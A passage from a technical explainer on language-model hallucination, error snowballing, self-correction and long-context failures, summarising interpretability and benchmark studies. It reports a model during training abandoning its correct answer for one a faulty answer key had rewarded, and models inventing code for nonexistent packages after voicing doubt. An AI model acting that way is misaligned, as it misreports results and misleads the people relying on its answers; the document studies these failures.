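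The gain is smaller for hallucination than it sounds. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. From the published accuracy and recall, one can calculate that false answers fell only from about 30 to 24 percent, and that the result depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question set | Unanswerable questions answered: margin → policy | Answerable questions refused: margin → policy |
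|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

The policy prevented most false answers on KUQ but few on SQuAD 2.0. On MuSiQue, it more than doubled the number of false answers but led to far fewer needless abstentions. Part of the overall gain may come from a better choice of threshold, because the researchers calibrated the policy's threshold on separate questions but left the margin's threshold at zero.

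The policy also improved accuracy on two new sets of questions by an average of 6.9 points. Repeating the procedure on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters gave an average gain of 6.3 points on those sets.

### Separating the model's state from the question's wording

The wording of the questions could also explain the strong result on KUQ. A question about an unsolved problem or a future event often has a recognizable form, so a program might identify it from the words alone. Nguyen and colleagues compared their policy with several other detectors, but not with one that used only the question's text.

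Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made that comparison on 784 other questions. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that had probably appeared in the training text, and 488 about matters classed as later than the training data. Kazei trained probes on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then checked how much better they did than classifiers that used only the question's text, subject and category.

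The clearest results were for questions that a model either abstained on or got wrong. Probes predicted whether the model would abstain or answer incorrectly 7.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-only classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, and 16.3 points better on Gemma 2 2B. The advantage on Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. At least in Qwen and Gemma, the activations contained information about whether the model would abstain that these classifiers couldn't extract from the question.

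The correctness of an answer was much harder to predict for Qwen. The probe gained at most 3 points, which could be chance. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it gained 4 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Qwen3-4B gave about the same result as the smaller Qwen, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suggests that Llama's post-training is the most likely cause, because it included examples of abstaining on questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly.

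Qwen's abstentions also followed a superficial cue. It abstained 147 times, always on questions in the "later" group, nearly all of which mention a year. It abstained on none of the 153 obscure questions and got 102 of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain unless something suppresses the abstention, while Qwen answers unless something such as a recent date triggers an abstention. Kazei found no feature that marked wrong answers as wrong.

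### Making a model begin an abstention

Kazei also tried to turn wrong answers into abstentions by adding a vector to Qwen's residual stream once, at the last token of the prompt. When the added vector was 0.9 times as long as the residual stream vector, 97 percent of 30 previously wrong answers began with an opening typical of abstentions, such as "As of". But only 30 percent ended as abstentions, and in most of the rest the model gave an answer after the opening.

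Pushing Qwen toward answering turned 77 percent of its former abstentions into wrong answers, while 93 percent of its correct answers stayed correct. When pushed toward abstaining, Qwen still correctly answered more than half of the questions it had originally got right. The direction therefore affects how the reply opens much more than whether the model can produce the fact.

A control experiment supports this. Forcing the model to begin with an abstention's opening words, without changing its activations, also produced an abstention about one time in three. In ordinary replies the first token predicts what follows well, with 97.6 percent agreement in the larger study, but forcing that token does not have the same effect as letting the model generate it.

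Three methods each found a direction that had this effect: a probe, a sparse autoencoder, and a direct search for the vector that most increased the probability of an abstaining opening. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Evidently many directions can change the first token, so finding one that works doesn't identify the signal the model normally uses.

Gemma 2 2B was easier to change. Vectors no longer than its own stream turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random vectors. At much greater strengths, the figure reached 87 percent. These experiments are small, and Qwen graded the replies, including its own. A separate regrade of all the original Qwen answers agreed substantially with its grades. An automated check of 400 of the reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise.

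### Doubt followed by compliance

Sometimes a model's doubt is visible in the reply. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that doesn't exist, such as `dotenv-vault-lite`. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54 percent of cases and abstained in 31 percent. In the rest, they gave a sound answer another way, for example by correcting a misspelled package name.

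In about 19 percent of the hallucinations, the model wrote the code despite including a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible. Another 66 percent contained no warning. In most of the rest, the model solved a different task without indicating the change.

Dasu and colleagues found that the models that hallucinated least voiced doubt in a larger share of their hallucinations, 29 percent for the best three against 4 percent for the two oldest. The researchers suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. But much of the rise in that share comes from a drop in hallucinations without voiced doubt. The best three hallucinated on only about 26 percent of requests, so they voiced doubt and still complied on roughly 8 percent of all requests, slightly below the average of 10 percent for all 17 models.

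A doubt stated in the reply is the most direct evidence that the model produced relevant information and then failed to act on it. But the language model that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 67 percent of the time on whether a reply voiced doubt. The study also didn't count how often models voiced similar doubts about feasible requests, and a model that adds a warning to every reply hasn't detected a problem with any particular request. The study didn't measure activations either, so it can't show whether models had an internal warning sign when they confidently invented answers.

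Superficial features mattered here too. The models misused a misspelled package name only 14 percent of the time, but invented code for a correctly spelled, nonexistent package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, 94 percent of the time. Requests worded as internal documentation produced hallucinations 64 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those that began "I'm learning". Each request had only one wording, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models are more likely to answer requests that look routine.

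### Is it a failure of control?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. A model that invents a private person's birthday lacks the fact, so their claim can only mean that the model had information that the fact was missing and answered anyway.

Their measurements do not establish this for individual failures. They counted every unanswerable question with a margin of zero or more as a failure to act on a signal, without checking that the signal was present for that question. An AUC of 0.811 means that in about 19 percent of comparisons between an answerable and an unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the higher margin. Their policy recovered most of the failures on KUQ, which is consistent with usable information being available, whether from the model's state or from the question's form. It recovered very few on SQuAD 2.0,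 where the models may have misread the passage.

Their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which include many of the hallucinations that users encounter. Qwen's errors on obscure facts look more like the result of a missing signal, since the model never abstained and the probe could barely predict which answers would be wrong. In the Karpathy error, by contrast, the familiar name activated a signal that was wrong. Giving more weight to the existing abstention signal would not necessarily help in such cases.

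A probe alone can't locate the decision to answer. It shows that information is present in the activations, but that information may come from the question's wording, and the model may not use it. Interventions show that changing activations can change the reply, but they often use vectors far larger than normal, and several unrelated directions can have the same effect. The Karpathy experiment is more convincing than most because it started with a natural error, found active features that could explain it, and removed the error by weakening them. Repeating it on hundreds of natural errors would show how many have the same cause.

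The control account therefore explains some hallucinations but is unproven for most. It is strongest when a model expresses doubt but answers anyway, or when a large contribution toward answering outweighs visible contributions toward abstaining.

### How far the small-model results reach

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In four of the five model families in the margin study, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions, but in three of those four it also abstained more on answerable ones. In the fifth family, Ministral, the larger model answered more of both. Even within this range, size alone is a poor predictor of when a model will abstain.

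Qwen and Claude appear to have opposite defaults, so a circuit found in one model may not have a counterpart in another. This probably depends on how developers trained each model to abstain. The code study includes models with up to 671 billion parameters and shows that confident inventions persist at that size, but it can't show that the same internal mechanism produces them.

In reasoning models, the first token usually begins the hidden reasoning rather than the answer, and the model can change course many times before the user sees anything. A margin measured at the end of the prompt may therefore not predict the visible reply. Measuring it at the end of the reasoning would be fairer, but none of these studies did this.

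### Testing one unsupported answer

Someone who gets a false answer from a closed model can still test some of these explanations by changing the request and trying each version in several fresh conversations.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the name with an invented one of the same kind | The model abstains on the invented name but still makes false claims about the real one | The familiar name may have suppressed an abstention |
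| Ask whether the thing exists or the task is possible before asking for the work | The model identifies the problem | It had relevant information that it didn't use the first time |
| Reword a routine instruction as a question | The model abstains more often | The wording made answering more likely |

In the case of the bridge whose opening year the model got wrong, the investigator could ask the model when a nonexistent bridge opened. If the model invents a year for that one too, familiarity with the real bridge's name is not the explanation. With an open model, the investigator can also compute the margin. If it is barely above zero, a small change in wording may make the model abstain.

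When a model says it knows something, that is weak evidence that it does. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, and it leaned toward "yes" even when it had got every fact about that name wrong.

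## Explaining why a model builds on a mistake or reverses itself

Once a model writes a wrong token, every later prediction takes that token as input, whatever caused the error. The model may then support the mistake with further claims or take it back.

### Defending a wrong answer

When researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime, it answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. Both statements are false. Yet when they asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

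Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this pattern snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a certain state attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. A transformer can't reliably settle the prime and flight questions in one pass through its layers, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. GPT-4 got 17 percent of the questions right and ChatGPT 40 percent. The researchers then asked each model, in new conversations, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as false and GPT-4 87 percent.

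Every claim in that check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. But the same models had initially answered "yes", wrongly, to the senator and flight questions, so a general preference for "no" can't explain the whole result.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and greatly reduced the others. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering by default, so starting with a wrong "Yes" is probably a less common cause of errors than in 2023. A mistake partway through the reasoning can still lead to further errors.

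### Replacing the first error

If an early mistake stops a model from using what it has learned, correcting it should help, but replacing it with a different mistake should not. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem tested this in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), using obscure questions from SimpleQA. They took 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. In each answer, they replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

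When Sadi and colleagues replaced the first error with the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much. Among answers that the models continued after both replacements, 55 percent had no later error after the correct fact and 61 percent had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked each question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases, so they had almost no correct knowledge for the first error to suppress.

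Some of the improvement may come from how the answers were selected rather than from the edit. The researchers chose answers because they contained further errors, so almost any new continuation would probably contain fewer. Sampling new continuations after the original wrong fact would show how much of the improvement is due to this selection.

GPT-4 could check a small division in the earlier experiment, but the models in the later study could not check an obscure fact. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by asking the model about a supporting claim in a fresh conversation. If the model rejects the claim, its earlier answer probably led it to make the claim, whereas missing knowledge is the more likely cause if it accepts the claim.

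How strongly a model follows false text also depends on its design. Sadi and colleagues planted false facts in short passages and compared transformers with Mamba models trained on the same data. Mamba models combine information across positions without attention. At 2.8 billion parameters, the transformer repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and the Mamba model on 566. The prompts included examples that told the models to answer only from the text, so much of this repetition came from following instructions. A false line in the prompt may also affect a model differently from its own mistake.

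In long answers, false claims tend to come in runs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much more likely an unsupported claim is after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still less likely to make an unsupported claim in both cases. After a supported claim, the chance was 29 percent, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 50 and 80 percent after an unsupported claim.

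A run of false claims can also arise because one part of the subject is obscure. Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which excludes subjects the model knew nothing about but not subjects it knew only in part. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the one that began the run, so checks that rely on it are more likely to miss the later claims. Someone who finds one invented detail should therefore check the next few claims too, even if the model repeats them consistently.

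### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a simple formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1 percent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

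$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

By this calculation, the chance of success falls to 50 percent after 69 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent, and after 693 tokens at 0.1 percent. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025.

This formula does not depend on snowballing, because it counts an answer as wrong after one error, however many follow. It assumes that every token in every answer has the same error rate and that the model never corrects a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet those conditions.

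Suppose errors are correlated because some questions are much harder than others. On nine questions in ten the model makes no errors, and on the tenth it errs at 10 percent of tokens. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the share of correct 100-token answers is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 0.90$$

instead of 0.37.

Now suppose that every token has the same 1 percent error rate, but a model that has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of 5 percent of repairing the mistake at each later token. The chance that it is on the right track after $n$ tokens is

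$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n$$

which is about 0.83 at 100 tokens and hardly falls after that. The numbers are made up, but they show that even a modest ability to repair mistakes stops the decay toward zero.

The size of $e$ depends on what counts as a correct answer. If every statement must be true, retracting a false one doesn't make the answer correct. If only the final result matters, an answer with a wrong token stays in the set of correct answers as long as the model can still retract the error, so $e$ is much smaller than the rate of wrong tokens. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a result about declining quality in long outputs, but it rules out repair by assuming that later tokens never undo an error.

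Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer another objection in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that errors on these tokens matter most. But concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't by itself make an answer reliable. If all the risk in a 100-token answer falls on nine tokens, each with an error rate of 11 percent, the answer is correct only 35 percent of the time. The objection also depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the length of the answer, which they propose but have not measured.

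Kalai and Vempala point out that next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over documents. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that this kind of defence concerns what a model can express, so it doesn't settle whether errors compound as the model writes.

The best evidence against a general law of decay is that writing more can make an answer more accurate. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and add them, and measured how many steps each could complete in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 completed at most six. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176, which under the formula would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But in models that answered without reasoning, errors in earlier turns made later ones more likely, so the assumption that errors are independent can also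 fail because mistakes lead to more mistakes.

### Two competing answers

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a geometry problem and correctly found an area of 24 square centimetres. It then wrote that the answer was 48, objected, and wrote 48 again. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in the model's system card. The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Because a reward applies to a whole answer, training could have reinforced correct working followed by the wrong number. That would explain how the model could calculate correctly and still fail to write the result.

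Two analyses suggest that the model had memorized 48. Anthropic built an attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to an output, and followed the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. Its description for one token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". These analyses cover a single transcript, but Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys. It did not see distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

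A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, so it doesn't explain the reversals.

In this case, each objection to 48 was correct but the final answer was still wrong, so the last version of an answer isn't always trustworthy. To test for a memorized answer, an investigator can change the numbers in the problem. If the model solves the new version without trouble, the original wording probably triggered the old answer. If it still tends toward 48, the association extends beyond that wording.

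### An emoji that does not exist

When asked for a seahorse emoji, chatbots have written a fish or unicorn emoji, said it was the wrong animal, and tried again, sometimes many times. No seahorse emoji exists, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* notes that many people believe there is one, so the training text may contain the same mistake. Many other sea animals also have emoji, which makes a seahorse emoji a reasonable guess.

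A false belief doesn't explain why the model writes a different animal and then objects. According to the account in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the residual stream comes to represent something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final matrix then compares this vector with the tokens the model can actually write. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the vector has a strength of 1 for "seahorse" and 1 for "emoji", and that the score is the sum of the products:

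| Possible output | Match with "seahorse" | Match with "emoji" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Tropical fish emoji | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model outputs the fish because it can't choose the first row. Later predictions can reflect the mismatch only once the fish is part of the input. The model then writes that the fish is wrong and generates another answer, but its vocabulary hasn't changed, so that answer is also close but wrong.

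Futurism's *In Its Confusion* attributes the behaviour partly to ChatGPT's tendency to please users. That might explain why it keeps trying, but the missing token better explains why it produces the wrong animals. The geometry problem was different because the model could write "24" and sometimes did. No number of attempts can produce the emoji, so the only good answer is that it doesn't exist.

### Reversals at the end of a sentence

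A model may also finish the sentence that contains a mistake before changing course. Anthropic's 2025 interpretability research linked some late reversals to pressure to complete a grammatical sentence. This is plausible, because most sentences in ordinary text are completed, and "Wait" is much more likely to appear after a full stop than mid-clause.

Reasoning models often reverse right after stating an answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in which a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. When the model later stated an answer again, the next word after such a sentence was one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" at least half the time. After the last such sentence, a word like this came next only about 2 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues looked only at the ends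 of sentences, so we can't tell from their figures whether a model was ready to reverse earlier.

The token just before a retraction may therefore not be its cause. The mistake may be several words earlier, and an investigator running the test at the end of this section should edit it there.

### Missing errors in its own text

A model can correct a mistake in a user's message but miss the same mistake in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting identical errors in both places. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes, and the inserted error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected that sentence when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was at the start of the model's own answer.

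If $P_{\text{own}}$ is the share of questions the model gets right after an error in its own answer, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share after the same error from a user, then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that recovers from 80 percent of users' errors but only 20 percent of its own has a blind spot of 75 percent, because the second rate is 75 percent lower than the first. Fourteen open models without reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4 percent, while reasoning models had small or negative ones.

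Part of the gap may arise because a model always replies to a user's message but can select the end token after a complete sentence it has just "written". Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, perhaps partly because it forces the model to continue. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B recovered in 12 percent of cases normally and 87 percent after "Wait", slightly more than with reasoning turned on. However, the test contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

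The models had not written the inserted errors, so 64.5 percent isn't an estimate of how often they miss their own mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest.

Training data probably explains much of the difference. In typical sets of example answers for ordinary assistants, the median answer contained no correction words. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, but most of the test was, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than new facts.

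### Directions that change whether a model reconsiders

Tsui also compared the model's activations when the same error came from the user and from the model itself. Subtracting the average difference from the residual stream made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of their own errors, while subtracting random directions generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the direction of that average difference, so the word must work largely through a different mechanism.

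Some of what a model uses to backtrack is present before it learns to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a direction from a pretrained model and added it to the activations of a version fine-tuned for reasoning, which then backtracked more. The direction didn't raise the scores of words like "Wait" when the researchers passed it directly through the final matrix. It apparently represents something more abstract that later layers turn into such words.

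A model's confidence is a natural candidate for that signal. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters:

1. After each sentence that stated an answer, they added a prompt asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9.
2. They subtracted the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases.
3. They added or subtracted the resulting direction at the end of other sentences that stated an answer.

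Adding the confidence direction lowered the probability that a backtracking word came next by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. A second direction, computed from the difference between final answers and earlier ones, changed the probability of backtracking words about as much but had little effect on stated confidence. The confidence direction therefore seems to affect more than the choice of a few words.

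It is less certain that the models normally use this signal. Two of them were more likely to stop when their activations were further along the confidence direction, but the third showed no such relationship. Models also sometimes stopped while still unsure and wrote about how much time they had already spent.

### Recovering after going off topic

Models can also restart an answer after being artificially pushed off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary requests while steering their activations toward unrelated subjects. When asked to explain probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to describe standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

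The model restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved on their first attempts in less than 1 percent of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

A control experiment suggests that reading the off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it need not have detected the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the text to the same model without steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. Under steering, it restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases.

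The model's features still affect how often it restarts. Switching off 26 features related to being on or off topic reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not. Those 26 features don't explain the other three-quarters of restarts.

### Correction or habit

In the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues studied, 84 to 89 percent of answers contained only one distinct result, but the models stated it about five to nine times on average before stopping. Most returns to the problem therefore produced the same result again. When the researchers steered the models toward confidence after an early result, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the checking was unnecessary.

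Some of the checking was useful, though. Steering Olmo 3 32B toward confidence from the start lowered its score on competition mathematics from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. When the steering began only after the model had written 5,000 tokens, the score was 79.2 percent. A check that confirms the answer is also useful when nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

Models that reason in vectors instead of words can also reverse themselves, and a habit of writing "Wait" can't be the cause. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model changed its preferred answer on 32 percent of multiple-choice questions, and that its accuracy was 34 percent higher on those questions. It switched to the correct answer in 52 percent of reversals. In 72 percent, it abandoned the wrong option most similar to the question, so it can have abandoned a correct answer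 in at most 28 percent. The questions on which it reversed may have differed from the others, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that reversing helped.

Training can also teach a model the wording of a correction without making it better at correcting itself. After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples that began off topic and then corrected themselves, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. Tsui's fine-tuning did improve the same model's final answers. This may be because steering continued to interfere in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, whereas in Tsui's the model only had to overcome an error in the text.

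This evidence suggests that when a model writes "Wait", it is usually following a learned habit of checking, which sometimes corrects an error. The estimated remaining length jumps at "Wait", which fits this reading because a check adds text whether or not it finds an error. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that the earlier statement was wrong.

### Testing one retraction

The model that wrote 473 × 45 = 21,385 showed its working and then wrote, "Wait, no, the answer is 21,285." An investigator can find out what effect the retraction had by changing the text, letting the model continue many times from each version, and comparing the final answers.

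| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 21,385 with 21,285 where it first appears, and regenerate from there | "Wait" becomes much rarer | The model was responding to the error |
| The same | "Wait" appears about as often | Habit |
| Keep 21,385, remove "Wait, no" and block similar words | The final answer is usually wrong | The retraction helped to correct the error |
| The same | The final answer is still usually right | The working corrected the error without the retraction |
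| Start with 21,285 and add "Wait" after it | The model often changes to a wrong answer | The word can itself cause a false reversal |

Blocking only "Wait" isn't enough, because the model can write "But" or "Hmm" instead. Inserting a neutral phrase in the same place, such as "The working is complete", controls for the disruption caused by editing.

Fifty continuations of each version are enough to detect a large effect. If the final answer is right in 45 of 50 with the retraction and 20 of 50 without it, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take several hundred continuations.

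For this test, the investigator must be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, which most closed models don't allow. Pasting the text into a user's message is a poor substitute, because Tsui's results show that models respond differently to errors there. When a model's reasoning is hidden, the investigator also can't edit a retraction in it. In that case, the best available check is to work out independently which version is right.

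## Testing inputs longer than or unlike those in training

Some wrong answers occur because the prompt differs from the training data. A set of contracts may be longer than any text the model was trained on, and a badly scanned page may be unlike any of it. The reply can still look normal. Length is easier to study than content because an experimenter can change it without changing the facts or the question.

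### How a model encodes position

Without information about position, an attention head's comparison of the current token's vector, the query, with an earlier token's vector, the key, would give the same result wherever the earlier token stood. Most current models supply that information through rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) sets out. It splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, through an angle proportional to the token's position. With $h$ pairs and a constant $B$, called the base, pair $n$ turns by

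$$\omega_n = B^{-n/h} \text{ radians per token}, \qquad n = 0, \dots, h-1$$

Because the query and the key both turn, the attention score depends only on the distance $m$ between them:

$$S(m) = \sum_n A_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

The content of the two tokens determines $A_n$ and $\varphi_n$.

In a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns 57 degrees per token and completes 652 turns over 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns $10{,}000^{-63/64} \approx 0.000115$ radians per token, or about 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens and 217 degrees over 32,768. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens therefore covers every angle of the fast pair many times, but only the first 27 degrees of the slow one. If $\varphi_n$ is zero, the slow pair's cosine never falls below 0.89 in training. At 217 degrees it is −0.80, so a contribution that always raised the score in training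 now lowers it. Of the 64 pairs, 18 don't complete a single turn in training.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which small models had to find items hidden in prompts twice as long as their training texts. An ordinary model with rotary positional embeddings failed all 500 trials of each of the task's three versions.

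### Ways to extend the range

The simplest remedy, position interpolation, divides every rotation speed by $s$, the ratio of the new text length to the training length. With $s = 8$, the slowest pair again turns only 27 degrees over 32,768 tokens. But the fastest pair now turns 7 degrees between neighbouring tokens instead of 57, which makes neighbours harder to tell apart. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a loss of resolution. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) points out that interpolation can also create new angles between those seen in training.

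Two refinements, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, leave the fastest pairs nearly unchanged and slow the others. This preserves the order of nearby words but makes distant ones harder to use, because heads that match tokens by meaning rely mostly on the slow pairs. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests, YaRN kept next-token predictions good at twice the trained length, but the model retrieved information no better than one given only a cropped text. Good average predictions on a long document are therefore weak evidence that a model uses all of it.

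Many developers raise the base and then fine-tune on long texts. With a base of 500,000, which Llama 3 uses, the slowest pair turns less than 5 degrees over 32,768 tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives the minimum base for any desired context length. The fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and may worsen performance on short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and found the long-context version significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes one response, which is to train on a mix of short texts that use the original rotations and long texts that use rescaled ones.

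Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotations altogether. A transformer can still work out the order of tokens without them, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but it learns more slowly. They trained a model with rotations on 14 billion tokens, then without them on another 2 billion.

| Method | Success at twice the trained length | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | Any use of the longer range |
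| Position interpolation | 0% | Resolution between neighbouring tokens |
| NTK-aware scaling | 17–21% | Accuracy in matching distant content |
| YaRN | 1–18% | The same |
| Rotations removed late in training | 23–42% | Some extra training, if the model is already finished |
| Higher base and long-text training | Not tested | Computing time, and possibly skill on short tasks |

The ranges cover the three versions of the task. None of these half-billion-parameter models was trained on long texts, so the scores are weak evidence of how finished products would perform. Some developers of large models also leave the rotations out of certain layers or restrict some layers to nearby tokens, according to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026).

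Users of a closed model rarely exceed the input lengths it was trained on, because the provider limits the context window. The fault is more likely when someone runs an open model with the wrong base or scaling factor, so those settings are worth checking first.

### Distances that training rarely covers

Even inside the trained range, a model gets much less practice with long distances than with short ones. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair 2,047 tokens apart. In general, the number of times that training covers distance $i$ is

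$$f(i) = \sum_s \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

where $|s|$ is the length of text $s$. If every text filled the 2,048-token window, a quarter of the pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart and about 6 percent at least 1,536. Real collections also contain many short texts. In one widely used collection, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, found that the shares were below 20 and 5 percent.

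Researchers trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and one on texts of up to 4,096. They then measured the longest prompt in which each model could still find two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens once that distance between tokens had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. How often a distance occurred in training therefore predicted success better than the maximum text length did.

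An and colleagues then changed the distances without retraining. In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token to each token in order are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their method replaces these with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, plus a small adjustment to keep the nearest tokens distinct. The model then processes distant tokens as if they were at distances that were common in its training. Across seven open models, scores on the hidden-number test rose by an average of 18 points. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the weights and the text stayed the same.

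### Decline despite perfect retrieval

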